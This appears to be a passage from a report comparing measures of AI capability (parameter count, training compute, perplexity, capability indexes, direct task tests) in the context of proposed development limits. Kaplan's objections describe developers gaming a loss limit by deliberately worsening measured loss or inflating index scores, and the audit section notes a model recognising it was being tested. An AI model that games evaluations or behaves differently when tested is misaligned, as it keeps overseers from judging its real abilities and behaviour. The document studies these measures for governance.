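This is good evidence that parameter count does not determine ability, but much weaker evidence for the slogan's claim about compute. The two models have the same number of active parameters, so they also use about the same compute per token. The extra compute went into training, and perhaps into longer answers. "FLOPs" can mean the compute for training, for one token or for a whole answer, and the slogan is plausible for only some of these. Tang also had a commercial reason to make the point, because people had been asking why Z.ai had not trained a new base model.

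钛媒体 also describes an older experiment with Google's Switch Transformer, an early mixture-of-experts model. At equal compute, Switch-Base beat the dense T5-Base by 6.2 points on trivia questions but lost by 2.7 points on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions that can take several steps of reasoning. These results fit Tang's argument, as does Bojie Li's finding that recall of obscure facts follows total parameters. But Switch-Base also won by 6.7 points on Winogrande, which tests common sense rather than recall.

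Compute per answer is also a poor measure of quality, since a developer can raise it simply by making the model write more.

### Anthropic on training compute

Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that compute thresholds miss many of its models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, in some cases far fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier.

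backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes post-training. Anthropic gave an upper bound for "most" of its models and no figure for any single one. A commenter on the post adds that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could therefore have exceeded that bound.

Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains. As a result, a model's total training compute is a much weaker indicator of its ability than its pre-training loss. A developer might even stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

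Outside evidence also shows that the compute needed for a given result falls quickly. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models on combinations of public training recipes and datasets, one of each from every year from 2019 to 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better recipes 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 could match a 2019 result with about a 44th of the compute. Frontier runs are at least a million times larger, so the exact factors may not carry over.

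California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶ training operations. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵, which the EU already uses as its threshold for systemic risk. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

### Perplexity and OpenAI's proposal

Perplexity is the pre-training loss in another form. If a model gives the n actual tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

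perplexity = e^loss = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model reads `greet` and gives the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4, the cube root of 64. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity, here 1.39.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common yardstick for AI developers. Companies would adopt shared limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on superintelligence relative to people.

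The case for perplexity is that it summarizes broad ability in one number and doesn't reach a ceiling as ordinary tests do. It might also give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

OpenAI published log-perplexity figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own source code. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% to 47%.

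Most of the fall in log-perplexity is recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the testing organisation METR, found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since.

The figures are hard to compare between companies. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) objects that scores vary with the dataset and with the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. If one tokenizer splits a passage into 100 tokens and another into 80, a model that predicts the passage equally well overall has a loss per token of 1.0 with the first and 1.25 with the second. Measuring loss per character would solve that problem, but the choice of text would still matter. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a test covering 546 kinds of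 English text and code because a model's perplexity on one kind may not carry over to another. OpenAI used a single source, its own code, which outsiders cannot inspect.

### Anthropic's figures and objections

Kaplan welcomed the disclosure and responded with Anthropic's own loss figures. The fullest account is 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The table lists loss alongside Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index puts test difficulty and model ability on one scale, so it can score a model that has taken only some of the tests.

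| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The two companies used different test texts, so one cannot compare the OpenAI losses with the Claude losses.

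Kaplan mainly objects that loss does not reflect the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 has a much lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit on loss could block GPT-4.5 and allow the stronger o3. Loss is still informative, since the low-loss Claude models of 2026 are also far stronger than the Sonnets. It predicts well how strong the starting point for later training will be.

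Kaplan also expects developers to game a limit on loss. They could worsen the measured loss, with little harm to the finished model, by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pre-training or by adding a second training objective. Customers don't pay for low loss, so developers would lose almost nothing by doing this. To look weak on a capability index, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results. Developers who want to look strong can raise their score on an index by training on material similar to its tests.

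A limit might also push companies toward small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits, misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four related models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability tests after training and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

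Progress on the capability index did not speed up in 2026 as much as progress on perplexity did. METR's tentative explanation, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models may differ in how well they use extra output tokens. Perplexity measures one prediction at a time, while many tests let a model write at length before it answers, so an improvement in one may not show up fully in the other.

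### Testing on the task itself

A direct test measures what a buyer wants to know, but a good one takes a lot of expert time. Risse and colleagues' two experts needed at least half an hour per function to check 300 labels. Estimating a detector's recall to within five percentage points takes about 385 vulnerable functions, and at a base rate of 2.5%, an expert would have to read about 15,400 random functions to find them. At half an hour each, that would take about 7,700 hours, or nearly four years of full-time work.

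Researchers avoid this by starting from known security fixes. That approach takes little effort, but it produces the incorrect labels and duplicates that inflated the small models' scores on Big-Vul.

Running the models is a further expense. One attempt at each of CyberGym's 1,507 flaws would cost about $30,000 at the roughly $20 a run that Anthropic spent on OpenBSD.

Errors in the answers also limit what a test can measure. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a 57-subject exam, contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, and companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting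 harder to measure.

### The measures applied to GPT-4 and CodeBERT

Most of the general measures point the wrong way for the 2023 comparison on Big-Vul:

| Measure | GPT-4 | Fine-tuned CodeBERT | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | about 1.7 trillion, unconfirmed | 125 million | GPT-4 |
| Training compute | about 2 × 10²⁵, unconfirmed | about 6 × 10¹⁷ for fine-tuning | GPT-4 |
| Perplexity | defined | not defined | neither |
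| Capability index | can take most tests | cannot take most tests | GPT-4 |
| F1 on Big-Vul | 29% | 94% | CodeBERT |
| Balanced accuracy on newer functions (Li and colleagues) | 60% | 67% | CodeBERT |
| PrimeVul pairs right | 12.9% | 1.8% | GPT-4 |

The compute figure for CodeBERT assumes ten passes through the 151,000 training functions at 512 tokens each. It excludes pre-training, which took far more compute. GPT-4's training took tens of millions of times as much compute as this fine-tuning, but CodeBERT did better on the test because it was fine-tuned on Big-Vul's own labels. The number of labelled examples of the task used to train each model, 151,000 against none, would have correctly predicted this result.

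Perplexity has no direct equivalent for CodeBERT, because an encoder fills gaps using the text on both sides. One could instead measure how well each model predicts the labels of unseen functions. That would have favoured CodeBERT on Big-Vul, but it tests the task itself.

Whether a direct test would have predicted the result depends on the test's data. CodeBERT led by seven points on Li and colleagues' newer functions but trailed on PrimeVul's pairs. Only the Big-Vul test in the table gave it a lead as large as 65 points. Lu and Lagaisse's results on recent flaws suggest that such scores do not carry over to new code.
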